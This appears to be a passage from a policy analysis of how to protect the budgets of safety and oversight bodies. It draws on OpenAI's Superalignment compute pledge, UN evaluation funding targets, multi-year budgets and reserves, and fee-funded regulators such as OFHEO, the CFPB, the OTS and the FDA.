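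El Salvador shows this more clearly. Its constitution also guarantees the judiciary at least 6 per cent, in this case of the state's current revenue. On its first day in May 2021, a new legislature dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, and later that year it forced many older judges to retire. The guaranteed share was still in the constitution, but it did not stop the governing party from replacing the court's leading judges.

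A 2004 law in the Dominican Republic entitled the judiciary and the public prosecutors together to 4.1 per cent of domestic revenue, but governments have repeatedly budgeted less. Because this was an ordinary law, it gives the courts little protection when the same legislature passes a smaller budget. Late payment is another weakness, which Guatemala's constitution addresses by requiring the state to pay the courts' 2 per cent monthly and in advance, so that the finance ministry cannot hold the money back until December.

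### OpenAI's 20 per cent

The best-known promise of a fixed share for AI safety came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* promised that, over the next four years, the effort would receive 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had already secured.

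The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Kahn relied on unnamed sources, but Leike's statement supports his report that the team was short of compute.

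OpenAI then described the promise differently. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US senators that the commitment had never been for one team alone. Under this description, the 20 per cent could include testing products before release or screening users' requests for abuse. Both are real safety work, but a company selling a chatbot would have to do much of that work anyway, and it is a poor substitute for long-term research.

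OpenAI's original promise was vague enough to allow very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. If the team was supposed to have 20,000 of them from the first day, it was badly short by the following spring. But if OpenAI planned to raise the team's supply steadily from zero to 20,000 chips over four years, the team would have averaged only 2,500 in its first year. Leaders could have given it very little and said that the rest was coming later.

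The base was also fixed in July 2023, while OpenAI went on buying compute, so the promised chips would have become a smaller share of the total even if OpenAI had kept its word. If the company's stock had grown to 500,000 chips by the end of the four years, the promised 20,000 would have been 4 per cent of it.

A clearer base and a timetable would have made it easier to prove that OpenAI was behind, but they would not have given the team any chips, because the company's leaders still decided who could use them. Failing to give the team control over the compute was probably the most damaging omission. If the team had controlled the schedule for its own share of the machines from the start, the leaders would have had to take compute away openly instead of just refusing requests.

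There was no enforcement to make up for this. OpenAI did not appoint an outside auditor to check the percentage, and the researchers could not appeal to anyone above management if the allocation was missed. Their main remaining option was to resign and complain in public, which by then could not save the team.

Others have asked for larger shares. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 describe tests and safeguards for dangerous abilities, but do not reserve a percentage of compute or money for safety. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such frameworks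 and sets no minimum for safety spending.

In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for health research and technical work on "AI resilience". The pledge was a dollar amount rather than a share of a budget, and the announcement did not say how much would go to each cause. Because the pledge came from the foundation, it gave safety researchers inside the company no claim on the company's chips.

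### The case for and against a share

A percentage makes a shortfall easy to see. UNFPA had to report missing its financing target even in a year when it spent a record amount on evaluation, and US senators could ask OpenAI about its 20 per cent commitment. Cuts to a safety body without a fixed share can be harder to notice, as they could be for NASA's technical authorities, whose funding was part of a much larger account. A share can also spare the head of the safety body from asking managers for money every year, perhaps just after criticizing them.

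These advantages depend on someone having to respond when the share is too low. UNFPA's share stayed below 1 per cent every year from 2015 to 2025, and the agency could describe this as a stable trend. Its yearly evaluation spending nearly doubled in that time, mostly because the agency grew.

The percentage may have been wrong from the start. A statement quoted in a UNFPA newsletter welcomed the target of 1 to 1.6 per cent as "aligned with other recently recalculated funding targets of UN agencies". Similar organizations' targets are a sensible starting point, but they do not show how many evaluators UNFPA needs. A small organization doing dangerous work could need a much larger share than a large one that mainly gives grants.

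Critics also worry that a minimum will become a maximum, because managers can refuse further requests by saying they have already paid the agreed share. The UN agencies provide little evidence of this, since they have not reached their targets. UNFPA's range makes it harder to treat 1 per cent as the most its evaluators should get.

There is better evidence of relabelling. UNDP and UNFPA both reported higher shares partly because they counted differently, and OpenAI widened its promise from one research effort to all its safety work. Giving the share to a named body with its own accounts would remove much of the temptation to relabel, because other departments could no longer meet the target by describing their ordinary work as safety, though the body could still waste the money.

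Evaluation quality also varies a good deal among agencies that spend about the same percentage. In 2024 UNFPA spent 0.79 per cent, and outside reviewers rated 91 per cent of its regional and country programme evaluations satisfactory or better. UNDP spent 0.83 per cent, but only about half of the evaluations commissioned by its own units were satisfactory. These ratings are not directly comparable, because the two agencies evaluate different things and use different rating systems. Still, a member state that looked only at the spending percentages would have thought UNDP was doing slightly better.

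## Do multi-year budgets and reserves help?

Even a safety body with a guaranteed share of the budget may face a vote on its money every year, sometimes weeks after criticizing the people who vote. Multi-year budgets give those people fewer chances to punish it. Over twelve years, three-year budgets require four votes instead of twelve. If reports come out at random times, three-year budgets also lengthen the average wait between an unwelcome report and the next vote from six months to eighteen. By then the angriest officials may have calmed down or left.

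A multi-year budget makes each funding vote matter more. A hostile majority can cut three years of funding in one vote, and inspectors may be tempted to hold back a critical report in the months before a renewal. A rolling budget reduces that temptation. Members add another year to the budget every year, so the safety body always knows its funding for, say, the next three years. If they refuse to extend it after a critical report, the body still has the funding already agreed and time to make its case.

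Members can also time the budget around changes of leadership. Suppose a director serves from 2030 to 2034, and the safety body's five-year budgets start in 2027 and 2032. The director inherits two years of agreed funding and negotiates one budget instead of five annual ones.

Carry-over lets the safety body keep unspent money, such as the salary saved on an empty post, instead of returning it to member states as the UN does. But a large balance can lead to calls to return the money. By the end of 2021, a UN fund for recovering the cost of services had built up a surplus of $448.5 million. The ACABQ, the committee that reviews UN budget requests, wanted a review to identify money to return to member states, according to the United Nations' *Delegates Diverge Sharply on Annual Programme Budget Cycle* (2022). A safety body would probably find a capped carry-over easier to defend, such as one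 limited to a tenth of its yearly budget.

### When nobody agrees on a budget

If the European Union has no budget by 1 January, it keeps spending under a rule called provisional twelfths. As Mazur (2024) explains in *Annual EU budgetary procedure*, the rule takes effect automatically, without a vote, and limits what each chapter of the budget can spend:

monthly limit = the lower of last year's budget and this year's draft ÷ 12

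A chapter that had €24 million last year can therefore spend up to €2 million a month. If the draft budget raises the chapter's funding to €30 million, the limit stays at €2 million until the budget passes. If the draft cuts it to €18 million, the limit falls to €1.5 million.

*Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2018/1046* (2018), which contains the EU's financial rules, set a looser limit on commitments, meaning contracts and other promises to pay later. A chapter could commit a quarter of the previous year's amount immediately, plus a twelfth for each month that had passed. A chapter that had €24 million the previous year and faced no cut in the draft budget could commit €6 million in early January and €12 million by the start of April. If a chapter needed more, the Council, where national governments sit, could normally allow up to four twelfths in total. The Commission, the EU's executive, had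 to propose the extra amount, and the European Parliament had 30 days to reduce it.

If the previous year's budget had continued automatically, the American threat to block the WTO's 2020 budget would have been weaker, because blocking it would have kept the Appellate Body's funding in place. The United States could still have withheld its dues, but it could not have used the other members' fear of a shutdown to pressure them.

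Under the EU's version, whoever writes the draft budget can lower the monthly limit by proposing a cut, and the lower limit applies until a budget is agreed. This would be a serious weakness for a safety body, because a director who wanted fewer inspectors would gain from a deadlock. The EU's external auditors are partly protected because they have their own section of the budget and prepare their own estimates, although the Commission still turns these into the draft. A rule based only on last year's figure would remove the director's incentive.

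New safety bodies would need a separate arrangement. Before the EU's 2011 budget, EUbusiness pointed out that any body without a 2010 budget line would get nothing until a budget passed. Founders could avoid this by writing the first year's sum into the agreement that creates the body.

The EU has used provisional twelfths only four times, in 1980, 1985, 1986 and 1988, according to the European Parliament's *The budgetary procedure*. Negotiators have missed their deadline for a compromise four times since the current treaty took effect in 2009, but each time the EU adopted a second draft. EU bodies therefore have little recent experience of operating on monthly funding. Belgium used a similar system for the first quarter of 2026. Its parliament has to authorize the monthly spending, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium moves to temporary funding mechanism amid budget delay*. An unpopular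 body would therefore still need votes to get its money.

### Checking the government's figures

Independent fiscal institutions are official bodies that check a government's budget figures. They are a good test of multi-year budgets because they criticize the people who fund them, and an unfavorable forecast can embarrass a finance minister. The OECD's *Independent fiscal institutions* reports at least one in 29 of the organization's 38 mostly rich member countries. According to non-binding principles the OECD adopted in 2014, multi-year funding commitments can give these institutions extra protection from political pressure.

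Hungary's Fiscal Council had three members and several dozen analysts. In November 2010 it complained that the government's draft 2011 budget did not show clearly how the government had reached its main figures, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). Before the end of the year, lawmakers from Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party replaced the council with a new board that included the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. The council's head, György Kopits, resigned soon afterwards, according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*.

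WordDisk's online encyclopedia entry *Fiscal council of Hungary* says that the government cut the council's budget from 835 million forints to 10 million, a reduction of almost 99 per cent. It describes the cut as a response to Kopits, who had pointed out an inconsistency in plans for emergency taxes. In *Minefield* (2010), the Hungarian government accused the council of overlooking serious flaws, which it put at 500 billion forints, in the budget inherited from the previous government. If that was true, it would hardly justify getting rid of nearly all the council's analysts instead of finding better ones.

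A three-year appropriation would probably not have saved the council. The governing party had enough votes to rewrite the law on the council, so it could have cancelled a longer budget at the same time. A multi-year budget can make retaliation more conspicuous, but that only helps if the government cares whether people notice.

In Canada, the dispute was over a promised budget increase. Parliament created the Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006 and placed the office inside the Library of Parliament, which controlled its budget. Kevin Page, the first officer, told MPs that he had expected C$1.8 million in his first year and C$2.8 million in his second (transcript, openparliament.ca). During the 2008 election campaign, he published an estimate of C$18 billion for the cost of the war in Afghanistan and received a reprimand (Maclean's, *Opposition parties defend Page's independence*). In a January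 2009 letter, he told opposition leaders that his office faced serious challenges to its independence and resources (Maclean's, *PBOWatch*, 2009).

The Parliamentary Librarian told a committee that Page's budget for 2009–10 had not been cut, according to the Parliament of Canada's transcript. He and Page could both have been right, because an office that expects C$2.8 million and gets C$1.8 million has 36 per cent less than it planned for even if its budget has not fallen. By December 2009 the Librarian was ready to request the full C$2.8 million for the following year, according to *Budget for 2010 looking good* (2009), a Support the OPBO blog post based on a newspaper report. Page had received a forecast of his funding rather than an appropriation, so the Library could put off the increase without breaking any rule.

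A 2017 reform made the budget officer independent of the Library and gave the office a clearer mandate and better access to information. The OECD describes the reform as a turning point after early years of tight budgets and staff shortages.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a multi-year settlement of £6.372 million a year for the three years to March 2028, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). An outside review had recommended a rolling budget that always reached at least three years ahead. The OBR says the settlement meets this recommendation, but the settlement is fixed, and when the OBR published the report in June 2026, it had less than two years of agreed funding left. The money still passes through the Treasury, whose figures the OBR checks, and Parliament still votes on it every year.

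Two events in November 2025 tested the settlement. The OBR lowered its forecast for underlying productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent when the government had little room in its budget. Then, on Budget day, a fault on the OBR's website let outsiders read its forecast before the finance minister had finished her speech, and the OBR's chair resigned. Almost seven months later, the funding for all three years was unchanged, and the OBR said that nobody in government had pressed it to alter its analysis. This is mildly encouraging, but nothing suggests that the government wanted to cut the OBR's budget, so the settlement may not have prevented anything.

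Inflation can reduce what a fixed budget buys without anyone voting for a cut. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the OBR's £6.372 million would buy about 6 per cent less in the third year than in the first. The OBR's non-executive members also want it to spend more on digital security after the website failure. An international organization's members could link its safety body's budget to inflation, but this would not pay for new kinds of work or a sudden increase in the number of things to inspect.

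A government that has agreed a multi-year budget can still weaken a watchdog through appointments. The Treasury, which recruits the OBR's chair, had not filled the vacancy by June 2026. In Canada, the interim budget officer's term was about to expire in early 2026 with no successor named, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over persistent delays in appointing new budget officer* (2026). Funding pressure and leadership gaps can also coincide. The Partnership for Public Service found that the five US departmental inspector general offices with the steepest combined reductions had all lost their leaders at the start of the administration and had no nominees to replace them.

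### The UN's move to yearly budgets

The UN has instead shortened its budget cycle. It adopted two-year budgets in the 1970s, began a trial of yearly ones in 2020, and made the change permanent in December 2022, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

The Secretary-General argued mainly that the old process was too slow. A two-year budget took more than five years from first plans to final accounts, according to the United Nations (2017). The published budget for 2016–2017, for example, did not reflect the development goals that states had adopted in 2015. He also asked for more power to move money between programmes. That might make the organization more responsive, but it would weaken one of the rules that stop management from taking a safety body's money.

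When the trial ended, the United States, Japan and Mexico told the Fifth Committee that yearly budgets had worked well. Russia replied that yearly budgets had doubled the Secretariat's workload without making the Secretariat more flexible. The ACABQ thought the Secretariat had not provided enough evidence about the effects of either system.

The change meant more negotiations for OIOS, the UN's internal oversight office. It previously defended its regular budget once every two years and its peacekeeping budget, which runs from July to June, every year. It now defends both every year, which makes four negotiations every two years instead of three. Each one takes staff time and gives anyone who resents an investigation another opportunity to question a post.

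Yearly budgets can also help a safety body whose work is growing. Under a two-year budget, OIOS might have had to wait an extra year to ask for more investigators as its caseload rose, although it lost posts even with a yearly budget.

The 2026 cuts also made the formal length of the budget less important. In June 2025 the Independent Audit Advisory Committee reviewed a proposal that kept all 116 of the office's regular-budget posts. According to IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates, responds to UN80 Initiative*, the Secretary-General sent his revised plan to the ACABQ on 15 September. It removed 20 of those posts. The peacekeeping posts had even less protection, because the audit committee's figures show that the General Assembly cut them partway through a budget period it had already approved.

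Even long-term budgets can be changed partway through. The EU sets spending ceilings seven years ahead, but it revised its 2021 to 2027 plan in February 2024. An organization could require a two-thirds vote to reopen its safety body's budget. If the rule applied only to cuts, a simple majority could still add money when the inspectors had more work.

### How many months a reserve buys

A long appropriation does not help if member states fail to pay their dues. A safety body can keep working for a while if it has a reserve, and the calculation is simple:

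months of normal work = reserve ÷ monthly shortfall

In the invented organization, if the largest state stops paying and management spreads the shortage evenly, the safety body loses $5 million of its $20 million annual budget, or about $417,000 a month. The table shows how long different reserves would last if costs stay the same.

| Reserve | Largest payer stops | Half the cash is missing | No cash arrives |
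|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| $5 million | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| $10 million | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The last column also applies if the director refuses to release any money. If the director passed most of the shortage on to the inspectors, the result would fall between the first and last columns.

A reserve protects the safety body for much longer if it belongs to that body rather than to the whole organization. Without its largest payer, the organization would be short $8.3 million a month, so a shared reserve of $5 million would last about 18 days. If the safety body held the same amount for its own use, it could keep going for a year.

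The General Assembly added $100 million to the UN's common reserve, the Working Capital Fund, from money left over in 2021. American dues for 2026, at 22 per cent of the regular budget, come to about $63 million a month, so the $100 million would replace them for roughly seven weeks. OIOS alone would need much less. Under the June 2025 proposal, $2.9 million would have covered the American share of its regular budget for six months.

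The safety body must also be able to spend the reserve without permission. The council that serves US inspectors general and the WTO's Appellate Body both had money set aside, but others restricted how they could use it. An outside trustee could hold the reserve, with instructions to pay the safety body whenever dues were more than, say, 60 days late.

Ordinary budget rules can prevent a body from building up a reserve. Under British conventions, the OBR cannot receive its government grant before it needs the money, so it relies on the Treasury to cover its bills as they fall due. Member states might similarly object to a safety body holding unused cash, especially when other departments are short of money.

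Someone also has to refill the reserve. The organization could use late dues to refill it before spending them on anything else, which would work if the largest payer were only paying late. If that state never paid, a $5 million reserve would give the other members a year to replace the missing money before the safety body had to cut a quarter of its spending.

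## What do regulators funded by fees show?

A regulator that charges the firms it supervises does not have to wait for governments to pay their dues. Many national regulators work this way. They are separate from the companies they inspect, so they are only a rough guide to a safety body inside an organization. But their history shows whether fees free a regulator from politicians and whether they make it dependent on the firms that pay.

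### Fannie Mae's regulator

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders, turn them into securities and guarantee the payments. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to check that the two companies could survive heavy losses. The companies paid for OFHEO through yearly charges, but it could spend only what Congress appropriated. In 1997 it had about $15.5 million and a professional staff of about 85, according to GAO.

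By keeping this figure low, Congress saved money for the two companies rather than for taxpayers, who weren't paying, and gave the companies a weaker regulator. In the mid-1990s OFHEO's director, Aida Alvarez, asked for another $857,000, an increase of less than 6 per cent, to hire experienced analysts and examiners. Members of Congress had already balked at the idea, according to American Banker's *Given Opening, Housing Agency Regulator Makes Budget Pitch*.

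OFHEO also missed the legal deadline of December 1994 for its main task, completing a stress test to calculate how much capital each company needed to survive a crisis. GAO reported that OFHEO did not expect to finish the test before 1999 and had not fully set up its programme of examinations. GAO gave several reasons for the delay, including problems in developing the test, so more money might not have prevented the delay.

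In the accounting scandals that followed, Freddie Mac had to restate $5 billion of earnings, and OFHEO began a forensic audit of Fannie Mae. The White House asked Congress to raise OFHEO's budget by 48 per cent, to $59.2 million, according to National Mortgage News' *White House Seeks More Money for OFHEO*. Inman (2004) reports that the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee and its senior Democrat both supported the increase.

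The Senate's spending bill offered extra money but reserved 60 per cent of OFHEO's whole budget for licensed auditors and their support. In National Mortgage News' *OFHEO Questions Funding Restrictions*, a spokeswoman says the restriction served no purpose and could harm the office's work. The senators may have wanted OFHEO to look for more accounting fraud, but they were also deciding what kind of inspectors it could hire, which left less money for the economists and examiners who studied other risks.

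In its 2006 report on Fannie Mae, OFHEO wrote that the company's lobbyists had worked to keep the office poorly funded and dependent on yearly votes in Congress. OFHEO had an interest in blaming the lobbyists for its own failures, but a post from the Atlanta Fed also uses OFHEO as an example of Congress weakening a supervisor through its budget.

OFHEO repeatedly asked to leave the yearly appropriations process. It met stiff opposition even with the Bush administration's support, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OFHEO Facing Opposition in Bid to be Removed From Appropriations Process*. Several bills in 2003 and 2004 would have let a new regulator spend its fees without a yearly vote, but the Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight* records that none got past committee.

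Congress replaced OFHEO in July 2008 with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which sets its own charges. FHFA's *Assessments* (2008) lets the agency use these charges to maintain a working capital fund. The law, published on govinfo, exempts the money from apportionment, the process by which the White House budget office releases funds to agencies. The budget office therefore cannot withhold FHFA's money as it withheld money from the council that serves inspectors general.

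The new agency's first budget was $120.8 million, but this included the cost of supervising 12 Federal Home Loan Banks, which another agency had previously supervised. The part for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was $75.8 million, 14.8 per cent more than the year before, according to FHFA (2008).

The change came too late to show whether better funding would have prevented the companies' collapse, because the government took control of both in September 2008, less than six weeks after the law passed. Hiring more examiners also would not have let OFHEO change the 1992 law's capital minimum, which was as low as 45 cents for every $100 of mortgages the companies guaranteed.

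In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld FHFA's funding against a constitutional challenge, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Ninth Circuit rejects constitutional attack on FHFA funding authority* (2026). But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the president could dismiss FHFA's director at will, and in March 2025 a new director, William Pulte, made himself chairman of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fee funding means Congress can no longer restrict the regulator's budget each year, but it doesn't prevent the president from choosing a director who also chairs the companies FHFA supervises.

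### Fees that Congress must release

Other American regulators still charge fees that they need permission to spend. The table shows who supplies each regulator's money and who decides how much it may have.

| Regulator | Who supplies most of the money | Who sets the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO (until 2008) | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Congress |
| FHFA | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks | Its director |
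| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks | Its head |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Firms and traders in the securities markets | Congress |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor owners and other licensees | Congress |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve | Its director, up to a legal cap |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The law requires it to recover nearly all of its costs from licensees and applicants, apart from some activities that taxpayers fund. Reactor owners pay a yearly fee, and companies that want a licence pay for each hour of review. Fees covered more than four-fifths of the NRC's 2024 budget of about $944 million. But the NRC cannot spend this money until Congress appropriates it.

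Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, recalled in his 2004 book *A Brighter Tomorrow* that in 1998 he had threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency changed its attitude to the industry. The NRC soon adopted a new inspection system that relied more on plants' performance data. Domenici thought the old system was burdensome without making reactors safer, and some NRC officials also wanted to concentrate on the greatest risks, so the threat may have hastened a reform that was coming anyway. Still, reactor owners would have kept most of the savings from his cut.

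An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. If the cap covered 15,000 hours of review at $300 an hour, but the engineers needed 20,000 hours, the NRC would have to find $1.5 million elsewhere or stop the review before they had finished.

Yearly votes do not always mean a small budget, though. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, sets its fees to match the amount Congress appropriates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets its own fees and spending. The growth rates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025).

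| Average yearly growth in spending | 2011–2014 | 2014–2017 | 2017–2020 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC (needs a yearly vote) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| OCC (sets its own budget) | 8.7% | 2.5% | −1.7% | 5.9% |

The SEC's spending grew faster than the OCC's in every period after 2014. The two agencies do different work, so this does not show that Congress's annual budget votes helped the SEC. But a regulator can do well under annual votes if it has enough supporters in Congress. OFHEO mostly found such support after a scandal, when the damage to the accounts of the companies it regulated was already done.

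### The consumer bureau

Congress tried to give the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) more protection than any of these agencies. It created the CFPB after the 2008 financial crisis to police loans, credit cards and other financial products. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it doesn't depend on fees or yearly votes in Congress. Each quarter its director requests what is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap.

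The original cap on the CFPB's funding was 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for employment costs. The cap was $598 million in 2013 and $785 million in 2024, when the CFPB drew $729 million. Because the base year was fixed, the Federal Reserve could not lower the cap by cutting its own spending.

Payday lenders argued that this arrangement took away Congress's power over public money, but the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds CFPB's Funding Structure Constitutional* (2024) explains that the Court treated the funding law as an appropriation because it specified a source of money and a purpose.

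Congress could still change the law after the ruling, and in July 2025 it lowered the percentage in the cap from 12 to 6.5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding*. This cut the 2025 cap from $823 million to about $446 million, 39 per cent less than the CFPB had drawn the year before. The change was part of a budget law, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

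The CFPB's own head did more immediate damage. In February 2025 President Trump appointed Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, as acting director. Vought declined to request more money and called the bureau's reserves excessive. The balance in its main fund fell from $350 million in April to $217 million in July. An earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, had also skipped a quarterly request in 2018 and used the reserve instead. Savings that should have protected the CFPB in a bad year gave acting directors who were critical of it a reason not to request more.

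In November 2025 the Justice Department offered Vought a stronger argument. By law, the CFPB's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department took to mean profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was losing money, so on this reading the CFPB could not request any. On 30 December a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, rejected the argument as an attempt to deprive the agency of money, according to Fortune (2025). Vought then requested $145 million for the next quarter, under protest.

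Two more judges have since reached the same conclusion. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) describes a September 2026 decision by Judge Ann Aiken, who held that the director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs. But the director still decides how much the bureau needs. If the law had required the Federal Reserve to transfer a set sum every quarter, Vought would have had to send money back instead of declining to ask for it.

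Winning in court has not kept the bureau's work at its former level. Its staff had fallen from about 1,723 to 1,174 by the time its leaders proposed keeping only 556, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026). An appeals court refused in June to let the cuts go ahead immediately (Cai, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans*, 2026). The bureau had already said it would move all staff to Washington, which was likely to make many resign.

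In the year to June 2026 the CFPB began one public enforcement action and closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). The bureau's leaders say they are concentrating on cases with identifiable victims. Whether or not that policy is sensible, the bureau's independent funding did not prevent it, because one person controlled both the money and the choice of cases.

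Some members of Congress want to end the arrangement. In September 2026 a House committee voted 28 to 21 for a bill that would give the CFPB a yearly appropriation and stop it from keeping unspent money (Mondaq, *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Ballard Spahr, *The CFPB Has Retreated*, 2026), so the bill will probably not get much further.

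### When a bank can choose its regulator

Funding a regulator through fees may make it less dependent on politicians but give it a reason to avoid losing the firms that pay. This was a particular risk in American banking, where a bank could change its regulator by changing its type of licence.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised US savings banks and was funded by the fees they paid. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, changed its bank's licence so that the OTS would supervise it instead of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Washington Post later reported that an OTS official had promised Countrywide's executives a less antagonistic regulator. The OTS had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide, though Countrywide also had other reasons to move, since the OTS specialized in mortgage lenders.

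Washington Mutual was the largest bank under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and paid 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If the bank had switched to another regulator and the OTS had spread the loss evenly across its budget, the agency might have had to cut about one job in seven. From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners found more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual, but their superiors did not make the bank fix them. In an email, the head of the OTS called the bank's chief executive his "largest constituent". Washington Mutual had about $307 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, and its collapse is still the largest bank failure in American history.

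The OTS might have been lenient even without the fees. Its leaders believed in light regulation, and Washington Mutual was making good profits while house prices rose. Regulators with more secure funding also missed much of the danger.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, so it stood to lose a great deal if Washington Mutual failed, and the bank could not avoid its insurance premiums by switching regulators. In 2008 the FDIC pressed for a lower safety rating for the bank, and the OTS resisted. The subcommittee also found that the OTS had hindered FDIC examiners' efforts to review the bank's loan files. The FDIC's possible losses are probably as good an explanation for its tougher attitude as its secure income.

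*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), by Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, found that banking regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees. It used jumps and bends in the regulators' fee schedules to compare banks that paid different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risks.

Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied state banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. The economists attributed the gap mainly to the states' concern for their local economies, and partly to a shortage of resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient out of self-interest, although state regulators, unlike the federal examiners in the study, depend on fees from state banks.

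After the crisis, Congress abolished the OTS, one of the competing regulators, and gave most of its work to the OCC in 2011. Banks can still choose between a national and a state licence, so the competition continues.

### Deadlines for drug reviews

Drug companies cannot shop around in this way, because only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new medicine for sale in the United States. In the early 1990s, companies and patients complained that reviews took too long, and people with AIDS were dying while they waited. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to finish most reviews by a deadline, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and 6 months for urgent ones.

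GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

Neither the fees nor the deadlines for reviewing drugs directly reward the FDA for approving them. A company pays an application fee when it submits a drug, whatever the FDA decides. In the 2026 budget year, this fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. Companies also pay a yearly fee for drugs already on the market, but a formula in the law determines how much the FDA should collect in total. One more approval therefore spreads the yearly fees over more products without raising the FDA's income much. The FDA can also meet a deadline by sending the company a list of faults in its application instead of an approval.

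The deadlines may still have affected the FDA's decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that approvals of new drugs began to bunch up in the last weeks before a deadline after the 1992 law. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
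|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of it | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that if 2 per cent of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, about 10 per cent of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare. In the same journal, FDA officials disputed the data and said they could not find the same effect. Carpenter's team defended its conclusion, and in 2012 he and other colleagues published a fuller analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline with later safety problems.

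Researchers outside Carpenter's group have found something similar. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so fast reviews were not dangerous in themselves. The FDA may approve the obviously good drugs early and spend the full review time on doubtful ones. In that case, some of the extra problems would have occurred without any deadline.

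In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that approvals also surge in December, at the end of each month and before holidays. Patients later reported more harm from these drugs too. This suggests a taxpayer-funded regulator with strict deadlines could have the same problem.

Other researchers have studied speed rather than deadlines, with mixed results. Mary Olson found in 2008 that drugs with faster reviews had more serious side effects, but Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, also in 2008, found no such link after allowing for differences between the drugs. Slow reviews also harm patients who are waiting for treatment. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access brought by the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at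 most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn.

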